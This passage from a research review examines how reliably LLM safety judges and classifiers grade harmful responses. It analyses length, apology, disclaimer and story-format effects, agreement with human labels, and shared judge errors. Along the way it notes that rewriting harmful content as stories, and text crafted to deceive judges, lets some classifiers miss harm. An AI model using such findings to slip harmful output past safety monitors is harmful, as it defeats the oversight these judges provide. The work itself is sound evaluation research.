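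Half of the 2,303 pairs come from one category, child sexual abuse material, so these averages may not hold for a benchmark that is mostly about weapons or fraud.

### Length in safety grading and quality grading

Language models that grade general answer quality often prefer longer answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) paired 50 answers with expansions about 2.8 times as long that added elaboration but no new facts. Each judge's score was the share of pairs in which it chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. The scores were +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4.

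The tie test uses the same measure in percentage points, so the two studies can be compared directly. GPT-4o, which was a judge in both, scored −0.04 on quality and −0.14 on safety. With 50 pairs, Soumik's scores have a margin of error of up to 0.28, so this difference is no evidence that GPT-4o treats length differently in the two tasks. The Claude scores were also close, at −0.12 for Sonnet 4 on quality and −0.05 for Claude 3 Sonnet on safety. Only the Llama scores differ widely, at +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B on quality and +0.08 for Llama 3 70B on safety. Part of the contrast between the studies therefore comes from the choice of judges, since the safety study included no Gemini models.

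The tasks probably matter too. Elaboration can improve an ordinary answer but make a harmful one worse, which would explain why most judges in the safety study leaned slightly against longer versions. The grading prompt used by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also included a worked example in which one answer is a longer rewording of the other and the correct verdict is a tie, which in effect showed the judges that they should ignore length. The prompt had no worked example for apologies, which had the largest effect.

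*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that preferred answers to clinical questions were systematically longer than rejected ones, but that preference was negatively associated with scores on safety-critical criteria. The study did not vary length experimentally, so it shows an association and not an effect of length.

Pairwise results don't show how length affects a single score. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) tested this effect on refusals in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*. For each of a set of harmful requests, they wrote a terse refusal and a padded one that added no content. Their judge gave both the safest score, 1 out of 5. Padding therefore did not make the judge stricter, but the test can't show whether padding makes a judge more lenient, because the terse refusals already had the best possible score.

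The same paper also examined 998 refusals written by language models. Longer refusals tended to get slightly higher harmfulness scores, with a correlation of 0.208, which accounts for about 4% of the variation in scores. But the refusals also differed in content, and a longer explanation of why a request is dangerous could reveal a little more about the danger, so the correlation isn't clear evidence of bias.

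A detector that checks a response repeatedly as the target model writes it tends to be stricter on long responses, because each check adds another chance of a false alarm. If each check independently had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a safe response would trigger at least one about 10% of the time over 100 checks and 39% of the time over 500. Real checks on neighbouring text are not independent, so the increase should be slower. *TRACE* (2026) found that most of the false alarms from two such detectors on one test set came from the longest fifth of the safe responses. Those responses may also have differed in topic or wording.

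### Tone-only additions and newer judges

In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) added fixed text before or after each of 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals from JailbreakBench, and used a program to verify that the reply itself was unchanged. Every judge graded each reply with and without the addition. Some additions were tone-only, meaning general commentary such as caveats or moralizing, while others also made a new claim.

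The judges were a keyword list, four general-purpose models (GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen-Plus and Claude Haiku 4.5) and two safety classifiers (Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b). GPT-4o-mini graded everything under two grading prompts. The general-purpose models are small or mid-sized, and the study tested no frontier models.

Like Weng and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues measured the variation between runs, by having most judges grade the unaltered replies three times. DeepSeek-Chat gave mixed verdicts on 4.8% of the replies, while the other general-purpose models and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b each did so on between 0.5% and 1.5%. Llama Guard 4's figure was 0.3%, but it comes from repeated grading of altered replies. For DeepSeek-Chat, the variation between runs was larger than any apparent effect of the additions, so the study can't show whether they affected its verdicts.

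Additions that changed only the tone of a response turned 2.1% of one judge's correct verdicts into errors and 1.7% of another's, four to five times the noise for each judge. The remaining language-model judges had rates of 0.6% or less. On the two affected judges, additions that made a claim flipped about three times as many verdicts as tone-only additions did, although a prompt to grade only the content greatly reduced the largest effect.

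These flip rates count only verdicts that were initially correct, so they include the errors that an addition causes but not the errors it corrects. An appendix gives the changes in both directions. After correction for multiple tests, no tone-only shift toward error is statistically significant, but four tone-only shifts toward the correct label are. Two additions each made Claude Haiku 4.5 flag ten harmful replies that it had previously missed, without missing any that it had previously flagged. Perhaps a warning that material is dangerous makes a judge more likely to detect the danger.

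In the most lenient tone-only result, an addition flipped 4.8% of one judge's correct verdicts, far more than repeated grading did. Of the changed verdicts, 14 became more lenient and 5 became stricter, a split that could easily be chance (p = 0.064 before correction). The addition clearly affected the judge's verdicts, but there is only weak evidence that it made the judge more lenient overall. On net, no tone-only addition lowered the number of harmful replies flagged by more than 9 out of 300 (3 percentage points), and the largest increase was 16 (about 5 points).

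Two annotators checked a sample of 145 items, including 100 flips, and agreed that the additions never changed the underlying content. They confirmed 90 of the 100 flips as judge errors. In the other 10, the benchmark had labelled a reply as a refusal when it contained usable harmful material. One annotator was an author, and the other, from the same laboratory, labelled only 40 items.

The additions in these studies are far milder than text designed to deceive a judge, which can make some judges pass every harmful response in a test.

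*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* also had newer judges grade rewritten advice in fields such as finance. GPT-4o-mini produced ten versions of each of 300 responses, varying the strength of judgment, formality, length and order. Safety verdicts on different versions of the same advice agreed 77.9% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 84.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and between 97% and 99% for the other four judges.

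The high figures overstate consistency, because a judge that calls nearly everything safe will agree with itself whatever the format. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for this, ranged from only 0.08 to 0.65 across the six judges. The low consistency may not be a format effect, since two of the ten versions deliberately made the advice more or less emphatic. The published figures combine all ten versions, so they don't show whether the judges rated formal or longer advice as safer.

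### Can a list be more harmful than a story?

Some of these format effects may reflect real differences in harm. A list separates the steps and puts them in order, whereas a story may scatter them among dialogue and description. Someone following dangerous instructions would probably make fewer mistakes with the list. Some grading prompts build this into their definition of harm. Zhang and colleagues, for example, use a scale for actionable content that reserves its top score for step-by-step detail that a bad actor could use directly. A judge that follows this scale might correctly score a list higher than a story containing the same facts.

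Format is easy to change. Eiras and colleagues needed only a 12-billion-parameter model to turn responses into stories, and anyone with a similar model could turn the stories back into lists. The list therefore has little advantage for a reader with such a model, unless rewriting it as a story lost steps or quantities. Rewriting can also add information. The story that Eiras and colleagues print includes a line of dialogue that illustrates one of the methods and does not appear in the part of the original they show.

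Yes-or-no human labels may not show a partial reduction in harm. Suppose harm is scored from 1 to 5 and the annotator labels anything from 3 upward harmful. If rewriting a response as a story lowers its harm from 5 to 4, the label stays the same. A lenient judge that flags only responses above 4.5 would flag the original and pass the story. This would look like format bias, even though the judge had reacted to a real reduction in harm.

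If the stories were slightly less harmful than the originals, that could account for some of ShieldGemma's extra misses, because ShieldGemma has a very high bar and missed half of the harmful responses even in their original form. This explanation fits WildGuard less well. WildGuard flagged 49 of the 50 harmful originals and 6 of the 50 safe ones, so its bar appears to be slightly lower than the human one. Slightly less harmful stories should therefore have dropped below the human bar before WildGuard's. But WildGuard missed five more harmful responses as stories, while the annotator still called all 50 harmful. WildGuard's shift is therefore better evidence of bias than ShieldGemma's larger one, though it rests on only a few responses.

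The near-perfect human agreement also suggests that most of the 100 responses were clear-cut. By comparison, annotators in Zhou and colleagues' study agreed with the benchmark's labels on 92% of items, although those labels came from a classifier. Clear-cut responses make it easier to show that a rewrite has preserved the label, but they are a poor test of whether it has preserved the degree of harm. A more informative test would show annotators the list and the story side by side and ask which would be more useful to someone with bad intentions. The annotators could also try to write out the steps from the story alone.

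Whether adding a disclaimer should change a response's score also depends on the definition of harm. On the five-point policy scale in Zhang and colleagues' study, a 3 means related content without the necessary precautions or disclaimers, so adding a disclaimer could lower the correct score. It should make no difference under a definition based only on practical help, and relabelling can't settle which definition is right.

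### Tables, JSON and code

We found no controlled experiments on harmfulness grading that compare tables, JSON (a structured data format) or code with ordinary prose. This gap is significant because target models often produce all three, and classifiers trained mostly on prose may handle them differently.

The closest evidence on code comes from Zhou and colleagues. The two additions with the largest effects in their study both made a claim, but neither flipped any judgments of replies about malware and hacking (0 of 17 and 0 of 15). They suggest that judges are more reliable when the harmful content resembles code. With so few replies, however, the true flip rates could be as high as 16% and 18%. The category is also defined by topic rather than format, and a reply about malware can be written entirely in prose.

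For formatted text in general, the best evidence comes from quality grading. Soumik gave judges the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, a simple markup for headings, bold text and lists. On the same scale from −1 to 1, the preference for Markdown ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a smaller comparison of 30 pairs, two people chose the Markdown version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. Soumik did not test tables or code blocks separately. The results also don't show whether formatting would make a harmfulness judge harsher or more lenient. A judge might rate a harmful answer as worse if clear formatting makes it seem more useful, or be more lenient if the formatting makes it seem more professional.

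### Effects by format

The table includes only experiments in which researchers deliberately changed the form of a response and had judges grade its safety. "Lenient" means the judges rated the altered response as safer.

| Change in form | Direction | Size of effect | Judges | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullet-point list | None clear | False negative rate: −0.02 to +0.02 | Four classifiers, 2024 | Eiras and colleagues |
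| Formal news prose | Lenient for one judge, none clear for three | False negative rate: +0.12 for one, 0 to +0.02 for the rest | Four classifiers, 2024 | Eiras and colleagues |
| Story | Lenient for three judges, none clear for one | False negative rate: +0.10 to +0.24 for three, −0.02 for one | Four classifiers, 2024 | Eiras and colleagues |
| Longer rewording | None or slightly strict | Win rate: −2 to 0 points | 11 general models, 2023–24 | Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant |
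| Opening apology | Lenient for most judges | Win rate: −8 to +15 points | 11 general models, 2023–24 | Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant |
| Made-up citation | Strict for most judges | Win rate: −8 to 0 points | 11 general models, 2023–24 | Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant |
| Closing offer of help | None clear | Win rate: −1 to +2 points | 11 general models, 2023–24 | Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant |
| Tone-only commentary on harmful replies | Mixed | Share flagged: −3 to +5 points | Six language models, mostly 2024–25 | Zhou and colleagues |
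| Padding in a refusal | None | Both versions received the safest score | One prompted judge | Zhang and colleagues |
| Table, JSON or code | Unknown | No controlled test found | – | – |

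## Comparisons with human labels on model outputs

Rewriting experiments isolate the form of a response, but they use text that target models did not write in that form. Researchers test judges on unaltered outputs by comparing the judges' verdicts with human labels. One large audit found judges barely better than chance, while another comparison found 89% agreement. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in which responses people labelled and what they counted as harmful.

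### Near-chance accuracy in a large audit

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judges with human labels on 6,642 responses. Four open-weight models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, answered 100 HarmBench requests, either unaltered or under one of four attacks. People scored each response from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful. They graded the model's willingness to comply, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and hired workers for the rest. A review of 90 assignments found 95% agreement on whether a response was harmful.

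The paper describes 1,437 responses (78%) as harmful and 5,205 (22%) as harmless, but the percentages are swapped. The 1,437 responses are 22% of the 6,642 total, and the paper also notes that higher scores were rarer, so harmful responses must be the minority.

The judges were Aegis Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. On a balanced subset of 2,746 responses, many of their accuracies were close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Accuracy also depended on the combination of target model and attack. With unaltered requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly labelled 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Responses to unaltered requests were among the hardest to judge for Llama but not for Gemma.

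Moving JailJudge's cutoff would not have helped much on Llama 3.1 8B's responses, because its main problem there was poor discrimination between harmful and harmless responses, not strictness or leniency. The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a judge scores a random harmful response above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. JailJudge's ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across attacks, and even 0.64 corresponds to a d′ of only about 0.5.

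### The effect of labelling only flagged responses

The audit's main limitation is how the researchers chose the responses. A fifth judge, a fine-tuned model called StrongREJECT, first scored every output, and people labelled only those it scored as harmful. The researchers did this because most attacks fail, and labelling thousands of plain refusals would have used up the budget. As a result, every harmless response in the sample was a StrongREJECT false positive, and the sample excluded harmful responses that StrongREJECT missed.

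Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of prostate cancer screening, where doctors recommend a biopsy only for men whose blood test is above a threshold, so little is known about cancer in the other men. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, checking only positive results makes a test look better at finding disease and worse at identifying healthy people than it is.

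In the audit, the judge that selected the responses was not one of the four being tested, so the distortion depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as they do. In this invented example, two judges each catch 90% of harmful responses and pass 90% of safe ones, but some of their errors are on the same responses.

| Responses | Number | Flagged by the second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged by the first judge | 900 | 855 |
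| Harmful, missed by the first judge | 100 | 45 |
| Safe, flagged by the first judge | 900 | 630 |
| Safe, passed by the first judge | 8,100 | 270 |

If people label only the responses that the first judge flagged, the second judge seems to catch 95% of harmful responses but pass only 30% of safe ones. Its accuracy on this balanced sample is 62.5%, although it grades 90% of all responses correctly. This filter would make no difference if the two judges' errors were unrelated.

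The four judges seem to share errors. When three judges were all wrong about a response, the fourth's accuracy fell sharply, in one case from 0.59 to 0.30. However, the same pattern would appear if the human labels were mistaken, or if the human raters defined harm differently from all four judges.

The near-chance results therefore describe performance only on outputs that another judge had flagged. They are still relevant to anyone who uses a second judge to check the first one's flags. People judged 78% of StrongREJECT's positives harmless, so those flags can be very unreliable. The filter may also explain part of the difference between attacks, because one attack made up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gave StrongREJECT many more chances to produce a false positive.

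The researchers also propose a benchmark of the 41 requests on which the judges did best, where average accuracy is 70%. They chose the requests using the same responses they used to measure accuracy, so some of the improvement is guaranteed. Dropping the hardest requests could also exclude the subtler kinds of harm.

Results are less bleak when the labelled sample includes unflagged responses. For the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), red-teaming staff labelled 600 jailbreak attempts, and a panel of three judges agreed with them on 89.0%. The staff also re-examined every disagreement. Rechecking only disagreements can raise agreement but not lower it, so the 89.0% would be slightly too high if it was calculated after this step.

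### Eight judges on the same responses

Wan and colleagues labelled all 1,040 responses to one attack, so their study avoids the selection problem. The attack success rate under human labels was 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.66). The table gives each judge's rates and its agreement with the human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

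| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 0.69 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 0.79 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.65 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o, 1–5 scale, no stated criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no stated criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, 0–10 scale, stated criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 0.71 |
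| GPT-4o, yes or no, stated criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 0.81 |

Someone using only the HarmBench classifier could conclude that Llama 3 is the safer model, while someone using only OpenAI Moderation could conclude the opposite. Only the difference under Moderation is statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. That result came mostly from false alarms. Moderation wrongly flagged 34 of Llama 3's responses, 32 of which contained a standard refusal phrase.

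GPT-4o flagged 47 to 65 responses, depending on which of four grading prompts it was given, compared with 48 in the human labels. The prompts differ in several ways, so the comparison does not show which difference changed the count. The effect of the cutoff depended on how the scores were spread. On the 1-to-5 scale, counting only the top score as harmful reduced kappa from 0.65 to 0.31. On the 0-to-10 scale, the success rate stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% across several cutoffs, because most scores were near 0 or 10.

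The first author wrote the labelling rules after a pilot and fixed them before labelling, without seeing the judges' verdicts. No second person labelled the responses, so we don't know how often another careful reader would have agreed. Wan and colleagues also note that an annotator who can check code may be unable to tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country is false. The yes-or-no prompt with criteria may have the highest kappa partly because its definition of harm is closest to the annotator's.

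Their literature review suggests that many studies do not state their definition of harm. Of 76 red-teaming papers, 66 reported attack success rates, but only five developed their own definition of harm. Twenty-three gave no definition, and most of the rest relied on earlier work or on whatever the judge model treated as harmful. Only 13 used human annotation. The search covered major conferences up to June 2025, so the figures may not hold for company reports or newer papers.

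### Empty promises and disguised instructions

*HarmMetric Eval* tests judges on responses chosen to expose particular errors. Each harmful request comes with four harmful responses and eight harmless ones, which include refusals, answers to unrelated requests, a repetition of the request, and a promise to help that provides no help.

GPT-4o graded the responses with four published grading prompts, and with all four it usually scored harmful responses above refusals and warnings. It did much worse on empty promises, which are responses that agree to help but contain no harmful content. One of the prompts, taken from JailbreakBench, includes an instruction to call such responses safe, but GPT-4o still gave them an average score of 0.961 on a scale from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). For a request about stealing a neighbour's puppy, it gave 1.0 to a response that only promised a guide and 0.667 to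 one that described actual methods.

Another grading prompt, with a 1-to-5 scale, produced average scores of 4.66 for responses that merely repeated the request and 4.01 for harmful responses that began with a refusal and then complied. Because the harmful responses had the lower average, no cutoff could separate the two groups well.

Some classifiers made the opposite error, tending to rate harmful instructions as safe when they were presented as negative examples for educational purposes. One version of Llama Guard gave these responses an average score of 0.082, close to its scores for completely safe responses.

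The best existing method on the benchmark counts how many words from a reference harmful answer appear in the response, without using a language model. It scored 0.823 overall, compared with 0.750 for the best of the four grading prompts. Part of its advantage probably comes from length, since a response that only promises to help is too short to share many words with a full answer.

The test shows that these errors exist but not how often they affect published scores, because real outputs may contain few empty promises. It also counts a response as harmful only if it is useful. A researcher testing whether a model reliably refuses might reasonably count an empty promise as a failure.

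### Stricter judges and different definitions

One judge can flag more responses than another because it has a lower threshold for the same kind of harm or a broader definition of harm. If only the threshold differs, nearly all disagreements should go in one direction. Llama Guard 3 roughly fits this pattern in the data from Wan and colleagues, since 20 of its 23 disagreements with the annotator were extra flags. OpenAI Moderation does not, since it made many errors in both directions.

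A classifier and an annotator can define harm differently even when their disagreements run mostly in one direction. The HarmBench classifier's errors were mostly misses, and at least 14 of its 21 misses were answers to misinformation requests, such as fake news or fake reviews. The classifier may apply a narrower definition of misinformation, rather than being lenient in general, and treat other harms much as the annotator did. In that case, a correction that made it stricter on all harms would add false alarms in other categories.

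The same classifier looked strict in *JailbreakBench* (2024), where its false positive rate was 26.8%, compared with 0.6% in the data from Wan and colleagues. Many of the false positives came from 100 benign examples. The classifier checks for the requested behaviour, so it may flag a helpful answer to a harmless request. A severity estimate from either dataset would be misleading for the other.

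Nguyen and colleagues list four meanings of "successful attack": a policy violation, a response that isn't a refusal, useful help towards a prohibited goal, and proof that the task was completed. No single meaning suits every kind of harm. Bomb-making instructions may need to be correct to be dangerous, whereas a harassing message can be harmful as soon as someone writes it.

Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, had judges sort responses into four classes: refusal, evasion, compliance and gibberish. Some target models had answered a request about stealing card data by explaining how to protect it. Counting such answers as evasion instead of refusal raised one judge's non-refusal rate by 8.9 percentage points. It also raised agreement among three judges on the same contested responses from 49% to 74%.

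The same study shows that a judge can be strict at one boundary and lenient at another. Eight judges graded 900 responses from one target model. Qwen3-8B labeled 61.4% of the responses as non-refusals, the highest rate of any judge, but only 7.1% as compliant, compared with 24.8% for the judge with the highest compliance rate. In Rasch terms, Qwen3-8B's thresholds are unusually far apart, so a single severity figure would describe neither boundary well.

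Errors also vary with the subject. In the *AI Security Leaderboard* sample, the judge panel missed 33% of the successful jailbreaks about biology but 11.4% of those about cybersecurity. The labellers were not subject-matter experts, so some of the apparent misses in biology may be labelling mistakes. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* found that six judges gave fairly similar verdicts on violence but differed over advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice unsafe because it held that a language model should not give it. Lowering the other judges' thresholds for calling a response unsafe could not, by itself, bring them into agreement with that view.

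More specific instructions seem to reduce differences between judges. *GuidedBench* gives judges separate guidelines for each harmful question, which reduced the variance between them by at least 76%. This suggests that much of the disagreement came from vague criteria. But detailed guidelines may also make the task easier, so a shared definition may not explain the whole reduction.

*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found that they rarely changed their verdicts when the definition of safety they were given conflicted with their own. Weng and colleagues, however, found that judges changed many verdicts when a lenient policy replaced a strict one. How closely a judge follows a written definition probably depends on the task and on how far that definition departs from the one the judge would otherwise apply.

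### Agreement among judges

On another set of 900 responses, Llama 3.1 8B agreed with Bin Safi's reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, 78.0% of the time while labelling none of them compliant. The reference judge labelled 128 responses compliant and 71.6% of the set refusals, so a program that always answered "refusal" would have agreed with it 71.6% of the time. Agreement with a reference judge is also weak evidence of accuracy if the reference is wrong. Human annotators put compliance at 28.2%, while the reference judge put it at 14.9% on the same items. The human estimate is imprecise because its effective sample size was only 33.

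Unanimous verdicts can be very reliable when most responses are easy to judge. In Wan and colleagues' data, all eight judges gave the same verdict on 928 of the 1,040 responses, and the published counts imply that at least 921 of those verdicts matched the human label. But only ten of the unanimous verdicts were "harmful" rather than "safe", and the human annotator agreed with between six and nine of those.

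Consensus among the judges was less useful on harder responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* scores agreement from 0 to 1 using the entropy of the verdicts. With four judges, a unanimous verdict scores 1, a three-to-one split 0.19 and an even split 0. The average agreement score was close to 1 for several requests even though the judges consistently disagreed with the human labels. Filtering the data through StrongREJECT probably made such shared errors more common.

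Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how much independent evidence a panel provides. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent judges is

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The main panel consisted of five open-weight models, each used with two grading prompts. The average error correlation was 0.21, so the ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Three frontier models from different companies were more accurate on the same benchmark, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. On a safety dataset, the correlation was 0.60 and the majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly less than the judges' average of 71%.

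These judges chose the better of two responses and did not grade harmfulness directly, so the exact correlations may not apply to harmfulness grading. The calculation also treats any disagreement with the dataset's label as an error, so if several capable models reject a label for the same good reason, that counts as a shared error.

### Why these data cannot isolate response format

In ordinary outputs, the target model determines the content, length and style of a response together. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to identify which of five chat models had written a response. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In a test with four smaller models, accuracy was still 93.0% when the models had to write short, single-paragraph answers, and 91.4% when they had to avoid lists and other formatting. Standardizing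 length or layout therefore doesn't remove a model's style. A harmfulness judge could react to the remaining differences, but the experiment does not show that judges do.

A judge can be equally accurate on two target models and still create a safety gap where none exists, if it makes different kinds of errors on each. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of each model's responses are harmful and the judge is right 80% of the time for both. For one model, the judge catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 30% of safe ones, which gives a measured success rate of 60%. For the other, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, which gives a measured success rate of 46%.

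Human labels can reveal such a gap but not its cause. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama 3's 26 harmful responses and only five of Llama 2's 22. Llama 3's style might make the classifier lenient, but 14 of those 16 misses were answers to misinformation requests, so the topic could equally explain the difference. Llama 3's harmful responses might also have been milder, which a yes-or-no label would not show.

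Adjusting statistically for subject and length helps only if the data contain comparable responses in different formats. Even then, a model may respond with a story to requests it tends to refuse, and leave out details that it would have included in a list. The human labelers may also have format biases.

In Bin Safi's results for requests framed as fiction, the reference judge called 26 of the responses compliant. A 20-billion-parameter judge from OpenAI agreed on all 26, while Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B agreed on none and mostly called compliant responses evasive. The smaller judges may have been lenient towards stories, or they may have followed the grading prompt too literally, since it lists retreating into fiction as a sign of evasion. The stories may also have contained vaguer instructions than a direct answer would have. Eiras and colleagues could compare each story with a plain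 version of the same content, but these 26 responses exist only as the target model wrote them.

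## Can response format be separated from judge and prompt?

Generalizability theory and many-facet Rasch models can separate the effect of response format from the effects of judge and grading prompt if the same content appears in several formats. Ordinary benchmark outputs don't meet this condition, because a target model usually answers each request once, in one format.

If some contents in a dataset appear only as stories and judges flag few of them, the judges may be lenient toward stories or the stories may be mild. As with judges who share no responses, a Rasch model fits both explanations equally well. In generalizability theory, the format effect cannot be separated from the content component.

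Such data can still show differences between judges. Suppose judges A and B grade the same lists and stories. Both flag 40% of the lists, but A flags 30% of the stories and B flags 10%. The story format might not explain this gap, because the stories might all concern fraud, and B might be lenient about fraud in any format.

Rewriting each piece of content in every format mostly separates the effect of format from the effect of content, but people still have to rate the rewritten versions because rewriting may change how harmful they are. A researcher could instead randomly assign each piece of content to a single format. This balances content across formats on average, but it requires many more pieces and can't show whether format matters more for some than for others.

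### A reanalysis of four judges and four formats

The rewriting experiment by Eiras and colleagues can separate response format from judge, but not from grading prompt. Four classifiers graded the same 50 harmful contents as original text, bullet list, news prose and story, which gives 16 false negative rates. The paper does not report variance components, but they can be estimated from the published rates.

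A two-way analysis of variance gives mean squares of 0.2337 for judges, 0.0157 for formats and 0.0031 for what is left over. Subtracting the leftover from each of the others and dividing by four, the number of rates in each average, gives the components:

- **Judge:** (0.2337 − 0.0031)/4 = 0.058, or 90% of the total
- **Format:** (0.0157 − 0.0031)/4 = 0.003, or 5%
- **Interaction plus error:** 0.003, or 5%

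The corresponding standard deviations are about 24 percentage points for judges and 6 points for each of the other two. A 5% share still corresponds to a rise in the average false negative rate from 17% for the originals to 30% for the stories. Judges account for the largest share because ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful originals, while WildGuard missed only one.

The shares depend heavily on which judges, formats and errors go into the calculation:

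| Data analysed | Judge | Format | Interaction plus error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All false negative rates | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Without the story format | 98% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Without ShieldGemma | 66% | 9% | 24% |
| False negative rates converted to logits | 88% | 4% | 8% |
| False positive rates | 67% | 1% | 32% |

Nearly all of the format component comes from stories, so it describes these four formats and not formats in general. Eiras and colleagues chose the formats deliberately, and treating them as a random sample gives a very imprecise estimate. If the effects were normally distributed, the 95% interval for the format component would run from zero to 0.056, an upper limit almost as large as the estimate for judges.

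Response format accounts for only 1% of the variance in false positive rates, partly because Llama Guard 3 flagged more of the safe stories while the other three judges flagged fewer.

The interaction between judge and version can't be separated from error, because each judge graded each version only once. If every cell held a separate sample of 50 responses, sampling error alone would produce a leftover variance of about 0.0023 in the false negative rates, compared with the 0.0031 observed. This overstates the noise, because all 16 cells share the same contents and much of the error from sampling them cancels. For the false positive rates, the same calculation gives 0.0021, more than twice the observed 0.0009. The published totals don't show how much of the leftover variance is interaction rather than error.

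The components also describe rates averaged over 50 contents, so they are not comparable with shares of variance in a single verdict. Each classifier ran under its own default instructions, so the apparent judge effect includes any effect of those instructions.

### The most sensitive judge depends on the scale

Percentage points suggest that the HarmBench classifier was the judge most affected by stories. The log-odds of flagging a harmful response put WildGuard first:

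| Judge | Harmful responses missed, original to story | Change in false negative rate | Change in log-odds of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 6 to 18 | +24 points | −1.42 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 to 35 | +20 points | −0.85 |
| WildGuard | 1 to 6 | +10 points | −1.90 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2 to 1 | −2 points | +0.71 |

WildGuard's detection rate fell from 98% to 88%, which cut the odds of detection from 49 to about 7. The HarmBench classifier's rate fell from 88% to 64%, which cut the odds from about 7 to 1.8. The HarmBench classifier's drop is larger in percentage points but smaller as a ratio of odds.

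If WildGuard had missed two originals instead of one, its shift would have been −1.19, and it would have fallen from first place to behind the HarmBench classifier. A common correction for rates near 0 or 1 adds half a response to each count, which shrinks the two shifts to −1.57 and −1.36. Gupta and Tanwisuth use a similar correction because a rate of exactly 0 or 1 would otherwise give an infinite estimate.

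The choice of scale also affects whether there is an interaction. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, a psychology paper on why repeated statements seem truer, explains that two factors can be additive on one scale and interact on another. A single shift of −1.14 logits, applied to the three judges that became more lenient, predicts 15 misses on the stories for the HarmBench classifier, 38 for ShieldGemma and 3 for WildGuard. The actual counts were 18, 35 and 6. With 50 responses per cell, these data provide no good evidence that stories affect the three judges differently.

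According to *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times*, a suitable transformation can remove an interaction only if the lines on its graph don't cross. Llama Guard 3 moved in the opposite direction from the other judges, and no transformation turns an increase into a decrease. However, its false negatives moved in that direction by only one response, so they alone are poor evidence of a crossing.

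Ratings of general answer quality provide a clearer example of both cases. Nguyen and colleagues had three language models score altered answers from 1 to 10:

| Alteration | Llama 2 | Vicuna | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wordier | +0.18 | +0.21 | −0.28 |
| Fearful tone | −0.44 | −0.86 | −1.95 |
| Deliberate reasoning errors | −1.12 | −2.00 | −4.53 |

Qwen3 penalized a fearful tone over four times as heavily as Llama 2 did, but it also penalized real reasoning errors four times as heavily, so it may simply spread its scores more widely. The ratio of the tone penalty to the error penalty was almost the same across models, at 0.39 for Llama 2 and 0.43 for each of the others. Extra words raised the score under two models and lowered it under the third. A difference in spread cannot explain these opposite effects, and the average effect of 0.04 hides them. These shifts are small, however, and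 Nguyen and colleagues did not measure how much scores vary when a model rates an unchanged answer again.

### Leniency or lost discrimination?

The extra misses on stories could come from leniency or from poorer discrimination. In the signal detection figures below, a higher criterion (c) means a more lenient judge, and a higher d′ means a more discriminating one.

| Judge | d′, original | d′, story | c, original | c, story |
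|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 1.95 | 1.44 | −0.20 | 0.36 |
| ShieldGemma | 1.28 | 1.23 | 0.64 | 1.14 |
| WildGuard | 3.23 | 2.73 | −0.44 | 0.19 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2.93 | 2.97 | −0.29 | −0.57 |

For the HarmBench classifier, d′ fell by 0.51 and the criterion rose by 0.56. A formula in *How to test for phasic modulation of neural and behavioural responses* gives standard errors of about 0.42 and 0.21, respectively, if the two sets of verdicts are treated as independent. The increase in leniency is clear, but the loss of discrimination could be due to chance.

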